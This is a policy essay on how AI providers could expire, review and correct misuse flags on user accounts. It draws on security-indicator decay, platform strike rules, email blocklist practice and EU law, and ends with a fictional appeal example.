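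Misusers can also behave well on purpose. Some website owners followed Google's rules only until their sites passed a review, and an AI user who knew that restrictions end after 135 clean days could wait them out. If the company keeps the record for a while after lifting the restriction, it can react faster to a second offence. Good behaviour in one subject may also be a poor guide to behaviour in another. For example, six months of ordinary coding questions are weak evidence about what someone would ask if the company unblocked virology.

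#### When harmless people keep getting flagged

The calculation overstates the classifier's accuracy by assuming that harmless users never trigger another flag. Ruth, the veterinary nurse, certainly would. Suppose that people in her line of work get a wrong flag every 60 days on average, while misusers get a flag every 30 days. Misusers are then only twice as likely to be flagged on a given day, so a new flag should double the odds of danger. About 42 days without a flag would halve them again.

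A company that reasons this way would start with a 270-day wait and add 42 days for each new flag. Ruth would wait about 880 days on average. If the company instead restarted the 270 days at each new flag, she would wait nearly 15 years on average, because she would rarely go 270 days without one.

Even 880 days is far too long for a nurse who did nothing wrong to stay flagged. A classifier this inaccurate for nurses provides little information about them, however long it runs, so the company would need other evidence.

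### How security teams let warnings fade

Some organisations already use a formula to age their warnings. MISP is a free platform on which thousands of security staff share *indicators of compromise*, which are signs of an attack such as the address of a malicious server or the hash of a harmful file. As Mokaddem, Wagener and colleagues (2019), in *Taxonomy driven indicator scoring in MISP threat intelligence platforms*, explain, an indicator can start with a score between 0 and 100 that then falls with time:

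score = base score × (1 − (*t*/*τ*)^(1/*δ*)).

The base score depends on how reliable the source is and how confident the person who added the indicator was. *t* is the time since the last sighting, which is MISP's term for a report that someone saw the indicator in use. *τ* is the indicator's lifetime, after which the score is zero, and *δ* sets how much of the drop in score happens early.

For the hash of a harmful file, Mokaddem and colleagues suggest a lifetime of 60 days and a *δ* of 0.3. With a base score of 80, the score is still about 72 on day 30, falls to 40 by day 49 and reaches zero on day 60. Each organisation chooses a cut-off below which it ignores the indicator. With a cut-off of 30, which MISP's *Decaying of Indicators* (2019) uses in an example, this hash would expire on about day 52.

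Iklody, Wagener and colleagues (2018) first considered two simpler curves in *Decaying Indicators of Compromise*. They rejected a straight line because the score would fall at the same speed throughout. They rejected exponential decay, the kind in the rule above, because it always falls fastest at the start. An attacker's internet address, by contrast, tends to stay dangerous for the first few hours, then lose its value as more organisations block it.

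#### How well the formula works

Mokaddem and colleagues tried the formula on 583,783 phishing addresses, which they gave a lifetime of five days. In a two-month simulation, nearly 60 percent of the removals were correct and 40 percent came too early. An arithmetic error may explain some of the early removals. They wanted the score to halve after 72 hours, but with the *δ* they give, 1.3, it halves after about 49. Even so, the simulation shows that expiry rules introduce their own errors, each of which leaves a real danger unblocked.

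Using one lifetime for every attacker also works badly. SANS, a security training organisation, describes research on APT29, a hacking group that changes its domains quickly. After 18 days, the standard formula gave one of the group's domains a score of 64, while a version adjusted for the group's habits gave it 3.25. An organisation that blocks domains scoring above 30 would still block this one under the standard formula, but not under the adjusted one.

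AI misuse probably varies at least as much. If a thief used Ruth's account to write phishing emails, the danger ends when she gets the account back. A professional scammer may stay dangerous for years. A company that can tell these cases apart can set much better expiry dates than one that uses the same period for everybody.

#### Two features that matter for people

In MISP, a new sighting resets the score to its full starting value, which has the same fault as restarting Ruth's clock. CIRCL, the Luxembourg security centre whose staff helped design the formula, lists planned improvements in its training slides, *MISP and Decaying of Indicators* (2024). One is to add points for each sighting instead of resetting the score. Another is to make reports of false positives lower the score, which suggests that in October 2024 they did not. An AI company that copied the formula would need both changes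 before using it on people. Otherwise, each wrong flag would renew the last one, and a successful complaint would not lower the score.

The other feature is worth copying as it is. When an indicator's score falls, MISP keeps it in the database and lets each organisation decide whether to act on it. Mokaddem and colleagues point out that some members want to block attacks and so need few false positives, while others study attackers and need a reliable history. An AI company has both needs, so it could stop acting on an old flag while its investigators keep access to the record for longer.

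### How long strikes last on large platforms

Social media companies have been setting expiry dates for judgements about people for years. Their rules for ordinary violations are quite lenient, but a severe violation can end an account at once:

| Platform | An ordinary strike expires after | Repeated strikes can lead to | A severe violation can lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 90 days | No posting for one week, then two weeks, then permanent removal | Removal without warning |
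| TikTok (2023) | 90 days | Permanent ban | Permanent ban on the first strike |
| Meta's *Counting strikes* (Facebook and Instagram) | One year | Restrictions, then loss of the account | Loss of the account after one violation |

YouTube normally gives only a warning for a first violation. After that, three strikes within 90 days can end the channel. Meta gives no strike for most violating posts that are more than 90 days old when it finds them, but for more severe violations the limit is four years.

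YouTube keeps a strike on record for longer than it penalizes the creator. A creator with one strike gets full privileges back after a week, but the strike stays for 90 days. For the remaining 12 weeks or so, YouTube can see how the creator behaves with normal access, and a second strike brings a heavier penalty.

The choice between 90 days and a year matters a lot to people whom a platform repeatedly misjudges. Suppose Ruth gets wrong strikes at random, on average one every 60 days. She would have three or more active strikes on about 19 percent of days if strikes expire after 90 days, and on about 94 percent if they last a year. But she loses her account the first time she reaches three, which would probably happen within a year even under the 90-day rule. Expiry works well when errors are occasional, but not when a classifier keeps making the same one.

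#### Ways to clear a strike early

Meta lets many users remove a first strike by completing a short course on the rule they broke. It offers this once in 12 months and excludes the most severe violations. Over three months of 2025, 7.1 million eligible Facebook users opened the notice about their violation, 2.6 million started the course and 2.1 million finished it, according to Meta's *Creating Opportunities to Remove Strikes through Policy Education* (2025).

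More than 35 percent of the Facebook users who answered a survey afterwards said that Meta had misunderstood their post. Some of them were surely wrong, but the course clears the strike without Meta having to decide who was right or innocent users having to prove their case. But only about 30 percent of the people who opened the notice finished the course. The rest kept their strike until it expired, unless they appealed successfully. An expiry date also helps people who never open the notice.

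YouTube has recently softened its permanent removals too. In a pilot, some creators can request a new channel one year after YouTube terminated their old one. YouTube considers how severe or persistent the violations were and whether the creator may still harm other users. According to YouTube, creators can still appeal during that year, so a mistaken termination can be corrected before the year is up.

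### Short expiry or long retention?

People who favour short flags point out that most flagged people are not determined abusers. Bickert argued that most users are well-intentioned, that Meta sometimes gets its decisions wrong, and that long blocks frustrated people without teaching them the rules. Meta therefore stopped restricting most accounts until about the seventh violation. Security engineers make a similar argument about IP addresses. *Optimizing IOC Retention Time*, a blog post by the network security company Netresec, quotes RFC 9424, an internet standards document that recommends removing indicators at the end of their life to reduce false positives. Netresec suggests keeping an IP address for a couple of weeks after it was last seen.

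The best argument for having flags expire quickly by default is that expiry corrects errors nobody reports, which even a fast appeal process can't do. At the security company that Liu and colleagues studied, half of the complaints came more than 120 days after the flag. If every flag had expired after 90 days, most of those errors would have ended before anyone complained, along with others that nobody noticed.

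One objection to a short default is that it also releases dangerous people, a few of whom can do more harm than all the wrong flags together. *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), from the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, describes an example. The owner of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but the owner kept breaking the rules. Meta then disabled the account permanently.

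The Board upheld the ban. It saw the earlier restrictions as evidence that this user did not respond to warnings, and it wanted Meta to deter threats of violence. It also urged social media companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. A 90-day expiry would be hard to defend for an account like this one, or for OpenAI's record of the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

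However, those ten restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live, which had little to do with the posts. The Board doubted that this was an effective penalty and noted that Instagram had no other penalty between it and a permanent ban. So the case is evidence that some people ignore weak restrictions, but not that they would have ignored a month-long ban on posting.

#### When the possible harm is catastrophic

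The case for long retention is much stronger if the danger is a biological weapon. If a flag has only a 1 percent chance of being right and *H* is 1,000 times *C*, the rule gives a retention period of about 598 days, even though 99 of every 100 people with such a flag are harmless. Someone who worries about catastrophes can reasonably say that this is correct and that the burden on the 99 is small.

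There are two good replies. The first is that companies make mistakes about severe violations too. More than 750 people sent the Board usable comments on the Instagram case, and many of them complained that Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child exploitation content they had never posted. Nobody has checked these claims. But when Meta relaxed its penalties in 2023, the Board made the same point about its own cases, warning that Meta also makes mistakes with more serious violations, which "can severely impact journalists and activists" (quoted in Silicon Republic). The second reply is that a very serious accusation does more harm to an innocent person than an accusation of spam, which raises *C* along with *H*.

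The second reply is that *H* includes only the harm that the block prevents, not all the harm the person might do. If a banned user can open a new account or switch to another company's model, a ban might prevent only 5 percent of the harm. *H*/*C* then falls from 1,000 to 50, and under the rule the company would drop the doubtful flag immediately instead of keeping it for 598 days. A flag with a 90 percent chance of being right would still last about 994 days.

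But blocks may often prevent more than 5 percent. The owner of the Instagram account kept posting on other platforms, but to a much smaller audience. Someone who needs the most capable AI model to make a weapon may have only a few companies to choose from, so a ban from one could be a real obstacle.

Supporters of long retention could also answer that someone should investigate a doubtful flag about a catastrophic danger, rather than let it run for 598 days or expire. This seems right. If an investigator looks at 100 such flags and can identify the one dangerous person, that person's block can last for years and the other 99 can end within days. The default length then matters much less, because it applies only until the investigation ends. Investigating millions of minor flags would be too expensive, so those need to expire automatically.

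The two sides therefore partly agree. Bickert's policy kept immediate removal for the worst violations. The Board, which upheld a permanent ban, also wanted Meta to consider a "significant but time-bound suspension" where there are mitigating factors. The remaining dispute is mostly about which violations count as severe, and how many people flagged for ordinary violations would go on to do harm if their flags expired.

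AI companies could measure the second of these. For minor violations, a company could choose at random whether a restriction lasts 30 days or 90, then compare how many people in each group break the rules in the six months after their restriction ends. About 3,800 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 2 percent to 3 percent. Anthropic bans so many accounts that it should be able to find enough people without difficulty. The same data would show how quickly violations decline after a flag, and a company could use that rate in place of the invented half-life of 180 days.

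## How should notice, appeal and removal work?

An expiry date eventually ends a wrong flag, but someone who needs the tool for work can't wait 90 days. In a good removal process, the provider tells people which activity led to the flag, has a person review any appeal within about a week, and corrects errors that nobody reports. Email blocklist operators have had similar guidance since 2012. EU law requires online platforms to do some of this, though probably not for private conversations with an AI model.

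### What email blocklists do

Many mail servers filter spam by checking the sender against public lists of internet addresses and domains. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (RFC 6471; Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes how to run such a list well, but nobody enforces its advice.

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that listings expire unless the reason for them still exists. An automated list that detects spam quickly can drop listings after a very short time, because it will catch a returning spammer almost at once. A domain owned by a proven bad actor can stay listed for much longer. In their experience, listings on some automated lists are more likely to be wrong the longer ago the last problem was detected, which supports expiry.

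Operators should answer a removal request within two days and must answer within seven. They should not add conditions for removal beyond the published ones, and they must not charge for it or let their own list block the requests. AI companies could make a similar mistake by putting the appeal form behind a login that banned users can't use. Anthropic avoids this by letting banned users log in to appeal. OpenAI normally puts an appeal link in its email, but in *False Positive Account Deactivation*, a post on its forum, a developer reports receiving a notice without one.

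Many blocklists benefit from removing any entry on request, without asking for a reason. This works because they soon relist real spammers and limit how often anyone can ask. An AI company could do the same for its mildest restrictions by offering a button that turns off the more sensitive filters until the next violation. That would fix a one-off error but do little for Ruth, the veterinary nurse, because a system that quickly catches returning abusers would also quickly flag her again.

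### What the Digital Services Act requires

The final text of the Digital Services Act, from the Council of the European Union, contains four articles that bear on wrong flags:

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Hosting services | Explain a restriction by the time it starts: its duration, the facts behind it, the rule, any automation used and how to contest it |
| 20 | Online platforms | Accept free complaints for at least six months, with qualified staff supervising the decisions |
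| 21 | Online platforms | Engage in good faith with an independent dispute body that the user chooses |
| 23 | Online platforms | Suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time |

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" manner and reverse wrong decisions "without undue delay", but it sets no deadline in days. Under Article 21, an outside body normally has 90 days to decide a dispute, or up to 180 if it is very complex, and its decision doesn't bind the platform.

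Before suspending someone under Article 23, a platform must consider both the number of violations and the share of the person's activity that was illegal. AI companies could usefully do the same. Ten flags among 10,000 requests are much weaker evidence of misuse than ten among 20.

#### Which AI services it covers

A hosting service stores information at a user's request, and an online platform also makes that information available to the public. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts. They think it is also partly an online platform, because users can publish custom versions of it, called GPTs. Private prompts don't make it a platform, since nobody else can see them. Other scholars doubt that ChatGPT is a hosting service, because the model, not the user, writes the answers.

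On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the designation as covering the search function and says the status of the chat function is still open. From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. But the designation doesn't by itself give a banned user a right to complain, because Articles 20 and 21 of the DSA apply to online platforms.

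OpenAI lets EU users challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act. But its report under the act doesn't list the API or Codex among the services covered, and Anthropic treats only parts of Claude.ai as covered. Someone who loses an account over a public GPT therefore has a fairly clear right to be told why and to complain, while someone who loses one over a private coding question may have neither right, even though both bans do the same damage.

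#### How well outside review works

*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports early results from the outside bodies that look very favourable to users. Eder and Russo work for one of these bodies, User Rights in Berlin, which found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4 percent of concluded proceedings. However, many of these wins for users were defaults. In cases where the platform was supposed to supply the restricted content, User Rights made 66 percent of its decisions without the necessary information, and nearly all of those went to the user.

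Another body, ACE, provides a better guide. It found for the user in 59 percent of the roughly 3,000 cases where it could see the content, which is still a lot of mistakes among the disputes that reach an outside body. This lower rate also suggests that defaults inflate the 85.5 percent success rate in Maynard's totals.

Winning an appeal doesn't always change the platform's decision. User Rights reports that the final outcome matched its recommendation in nearly 90 percent of cases at TikTok but only about 13 percent at Meta. KPMG's *2024 DSA audit reports benchmark* lists internal complaint systems among the areas where auditors most often gave negative opinions.

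### Data protection and contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, is more useful for private conversations because it covers personal data on any kind of service. A flag on someone's account is personal data, so they can ask the company to correct it if it is inaccurate or add a statement if it is incomplete. The company can keep a disputed record while checking it, but generally can't use it. The company normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex.

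It is less clear what counts as an inaccurate flag. A company could argue that a misuse score of 0.93 is accurate because the classifier produced that number. The flagged person might do better to argue that the record is incomplete without a note explaining that the work was legitimate.

The regulation also gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a chatbot used for recipes is probably not significant enough, but a freelancer who loses their main working tool has a stronger case. There are exceptions, including for decisions necessary for a contract, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

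The United States has no general federal law that gives AI users equivalent rights, so their rights depend largely on the company's terms. In *Transparency & content moderation*, OpenAI promises to reverse a decision if an appeal succeeds, but says only that it "may notify" users of its reasons and "may reassess" the decision. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, cautions in its analysis *OpenAI · Usage Policies* that mentioning an appeals process may not create a contractual right to one. A large business customer can try to negotiate notice and a deadline into its contract, an option Ruth doesn't have.

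### Eight measures and their trade-offs

Companies can improve their procedures without waiting for courts to settle which laws apply.

#### Name the activity that led to the flag

A useful notice identifies the flagged request, the rule it was judged to break, the restriction and its end date. The developer whose notice had no appeal link could only guess that a set of commands for moving a server was the cause, and it is hard to contest a decision without knowing the reason for it. Hijacked websites also recovered much more often when Google sent their owners examples of the infected pages.

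This takes little work when one request caused the flag, because the company already has that request on file. A pattern across hundreds of requests is harder to explain, and staff might have to choose a few examples.

Attackers could use the notices to learn what the classifier catches. A company can reduce this risk by naming the request and the rule while keeping the score and threshold secret. Lewis and Sergeant suggest a similar compromise for email blocklists, where operators publish the history of a listing but can hide details that would help spammers, such as the location of an address set up to trap them. If a company suspects that someone is planning violence, it may need to delay the notice to avoid warning them.

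#### Recheck flags on a schedule

An AI company could recheck each restricted account after, say, 7, 30 and 90 days, and lift the restriction unless it finds new violations. Google removed about half the entries on its malware list the first time it systematically rechecked them. The rechecks would mostly require extra computing, since the classifier has already scored the person's activity in the meantime.

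Choosing recheck dates at random would make it harder for an abuser to behave well until the recheck and then resume the abuse. Lewis and Sergeant advise operators to describe their expiry policy only in general terms for much the same reason. To protect people like Ruth, the company should also have someone confirm a new flag before extending a restriction because of it. Rechecks don't help people under a full ban.

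#### Set a deadline for human review

Seven days, the outer limit for mail lists, would be a reasonable target for deciding appeals. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, or about 2,200 a day. It would need roughly 70 full-time reviewers if each appeal took ten minutes and more than 400 if each took an hour, so it would have to settle simple cases, such as bans over an unsupported country, more quickly.

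A deadline gives people a reason to flood the queue with appeals, especially if a ban ends automatically when the company misses the date. For minor violations, a missed deadline could instead reduce the ban to a milder restriction. The company could also stop processing appeals from people who repeatedly file baseless ones, as Article 23 requires of online platforms. Reviewers might also meet the deadline by rejecting every appeal, so someone else needs to check a sample of their decisions.

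#### Restrict people instead of banning them during an appeal

People who appeal a ban could keep access to a weaker model until the company decides. This would limit the damage from a slow review and give the reviewer recent behaviour to look at.

Anthropic's reviewers reversed about 11 of every 100 appealed bans. If their decisions are usually right, the policy would give temporary access to about 89 rightly banned people for every 11 wrongly banned. It is worthwhile only if the good a day's access does each wrongly banned person is at least eight times the harm each rightly banned person does with it. That seems likely for spam or a breach of the terms of service, since a weaker model adds little to what a spammer can get elsewhere. It is much less likely for credible threats of violence, so the policy should exclude them.

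Some people would appeal just to keep their access. A company could limit each person to one appeal a year, but this would work only if the company could recognise someone who opens a new account.

#### Audit people who never appeal

Staff could re-examine a random sample of 1,500 bans, drawn from all bans, including those that nobody appealed. They would expect to find 7 or 8 mistakes if 0.5 percent of bans were wrong, and 150 if 10 percent were. Anthropic's published totals fit both rates equally well. At 20 minutes per ban, the audit would take 500 hours.

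Users can't do much to game a random audit, but a company can skew one by sampling easy cases or letting the team that made the decisions grade them. Outsiders should therefore choose the sample and check some of the results. The audit also intrudes on privacy, because staff would read conversations of people who never asked for a review.

#### Rerun old flags when the classifier changes

Lewis and Sergeant recommend that mail blocklist operators be prepared to remove every doubtful entry at once when they discover that a detector has malfunctioned. They cite a popular list whose operators switch off the faulty detector, delete all the listings it produced and publish a short explanation.

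OpenAI did something similar after its mistaken suspensions in June 2026. According to Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), a copy of the company's incident log, OpenAI restored the accounts in bulk, emailed their owners, and closed the incident about 17 hours after opening it. The bulk repair may have missed some people. In *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, a forum thread about a mass suspension in mid-2026, one person replied that a user's appeal may have been processed before the wider fix, and that an account still suspended probably needs individual review.

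A company can do the same after an ordinary retraining. If Anthropic rechecked the conversations behind its June biology flags with the classifier it introduced in August, it would probably clear most of the flags. This takes little computing because only flagged conversations have to be rechecked. But the company can recheck a conversation only while it still has the text, so it has good reason to delete the text and the score together.

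A new classifier will miss some real misuse that the old one caught, so staff should check severe flags before clearing them. Companies should also be cautious about using a stricter classifier to punish users for old requests that the rules allowed at the time.

#### Send corrections wherever the flag went

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says a ban may extend to the user's other accounts, so a wrong flag can spread within one company. It can also reach other companies through sharing programs such as Lantern. EU data-protection law already requires a company that corrects personal data to tell each recipient of that data about the correction, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

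Sending corrections to everyone who received a flag mainly requires a log of recipients, which is easy to keep from the start but nearly impossible to reconstruct later. One fraudulent appeal could clear an abuser everywhere, so recipients should treat a correction as a reason to recheck their own decision promptly, and keep a restriction only if they have evidence of their own.

#### Publish the time to correction

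Article 15 of the Digital Services Act requires services to report the median time they take to decide complaints and how many decisions they reverse. That median can be misleading when nearly all complaints are invalid, because it shows almost nothing about how long a valid one takes. Automattic's *Report Appeals*, for example, includes a response time alongside 161 appeals, 159 of which the company classed as invalid.

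A better measure is the time from the original flag to its correction, counting only flags that turned out to be wrong. This includes the delay before the flagged person noticed the problem. The company knows both dates, so calculating it would take almost no work. A company could still improve the figure by refusing to admit its slowest mistakes, so it should also publish the results of random audits. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, which might be another way to get these numbers.

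### Do explanations and easy appeals help abusers?

Notices and appeals help abusers to some extent. Some phishing tools already contest Safe Browsing blocks automatically with made-up stories, and a language model can write a convincing story about a security job in seconds. An attacker with 50 accounts could also compare the notices each one receives and work out roughly where the limits are.

An attacker can already learn much of what a notice would reveal, because a refusal shows immediately that the classifier caught the request. The notice adds the name of the rule, which helps someone with one account and no idea what went wrong far more than it helps someone who can run experiments on 50 accounts.

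How much an abuser gains from a false appeal also depends on how hard it is to open a new account. If opening one takes two minutes, an abuser gains little by spending a week on an appeal. If the company checks identity documents, the abuser gains more from a false appeal, but the company can limit each person to a few appeals. In both cases, the classifier still checks every request after the company restores access.

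These replies are weakest for the most dangerous misuse. Lewis and Sergeant can recommend generous removal partly because a few extra spammers make little difference to a mail list, whereas one person building a biological weapon could do enormous harm. When a flag concerns misuse of that kind, a company could reasonably give a vaguer explanation and keep the block in place during the appeal. It should then assign an experienced investigator quickly, because an innocent person has fewer ways to respond.

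### One appeal from flag to cleared record

Imani, a fictional freelance security researcher in Lisbon, is checking whether a software update has fixed a flaw in a client's file server. On Tuesday 2 March, she asks an AI model for code that exploits the flaw. The company that runs the model has adopted all eight measures. Its classifier flags three of her requests, and the system routes her security questions to a weaker model for 30 days. Her other work is unaffected. The notice quotes the three requests, names the rule against developing exploits and states that no person has reviewed the decision.

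She appeals that evening, attaching the client's letter authorising the test and a link to the public description of the flaw. A reviewer opens the case on Thursday. Anyone could forge such a letter, so the reviewer writes to the client's security team at an address listed on the client's website. The team confirms the job on Monday 8 March, and the reviewer lifts the restriction that afternoon, six days after the flag.

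If the client had not replied, the reviewer could have looked for signs of similar legitimate work in Imani's account, and the restriction would have ended on 1 April anyway. If the reviewer had rejected the appeal, Imani could have asked for a correction under data-protection law, but she might not have been able to use an outside dispute body because her requests were private.

Getting her access back doesn't clear her record, so the company also marks the three flags as overturned and stops counting them towards any pattern of violations. It keeps the reviewer's note for as long as it keeps the conversation, so that another reviewer won't have to start again. It also sends the correction to another AI company that had received a warning about her. That company rechecks her account and lifts its own restriction on 11 March. Without the correction, she would have needed a second appeal and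 might not have known where the second restriction came from.

The classifier may well flag Imani's next test too. She can apply for verified access, and the reviewer also passes her case to the team that trains the classifier. In May, the company releases a new version and uses it to recheck a year of old flags. The company finds 400 other people whom the old version had flagged for testing known security fixes. Only 14 of them had appealed. After staff check the cases, the company clears the remaining 386 and emails them to explain what happened.
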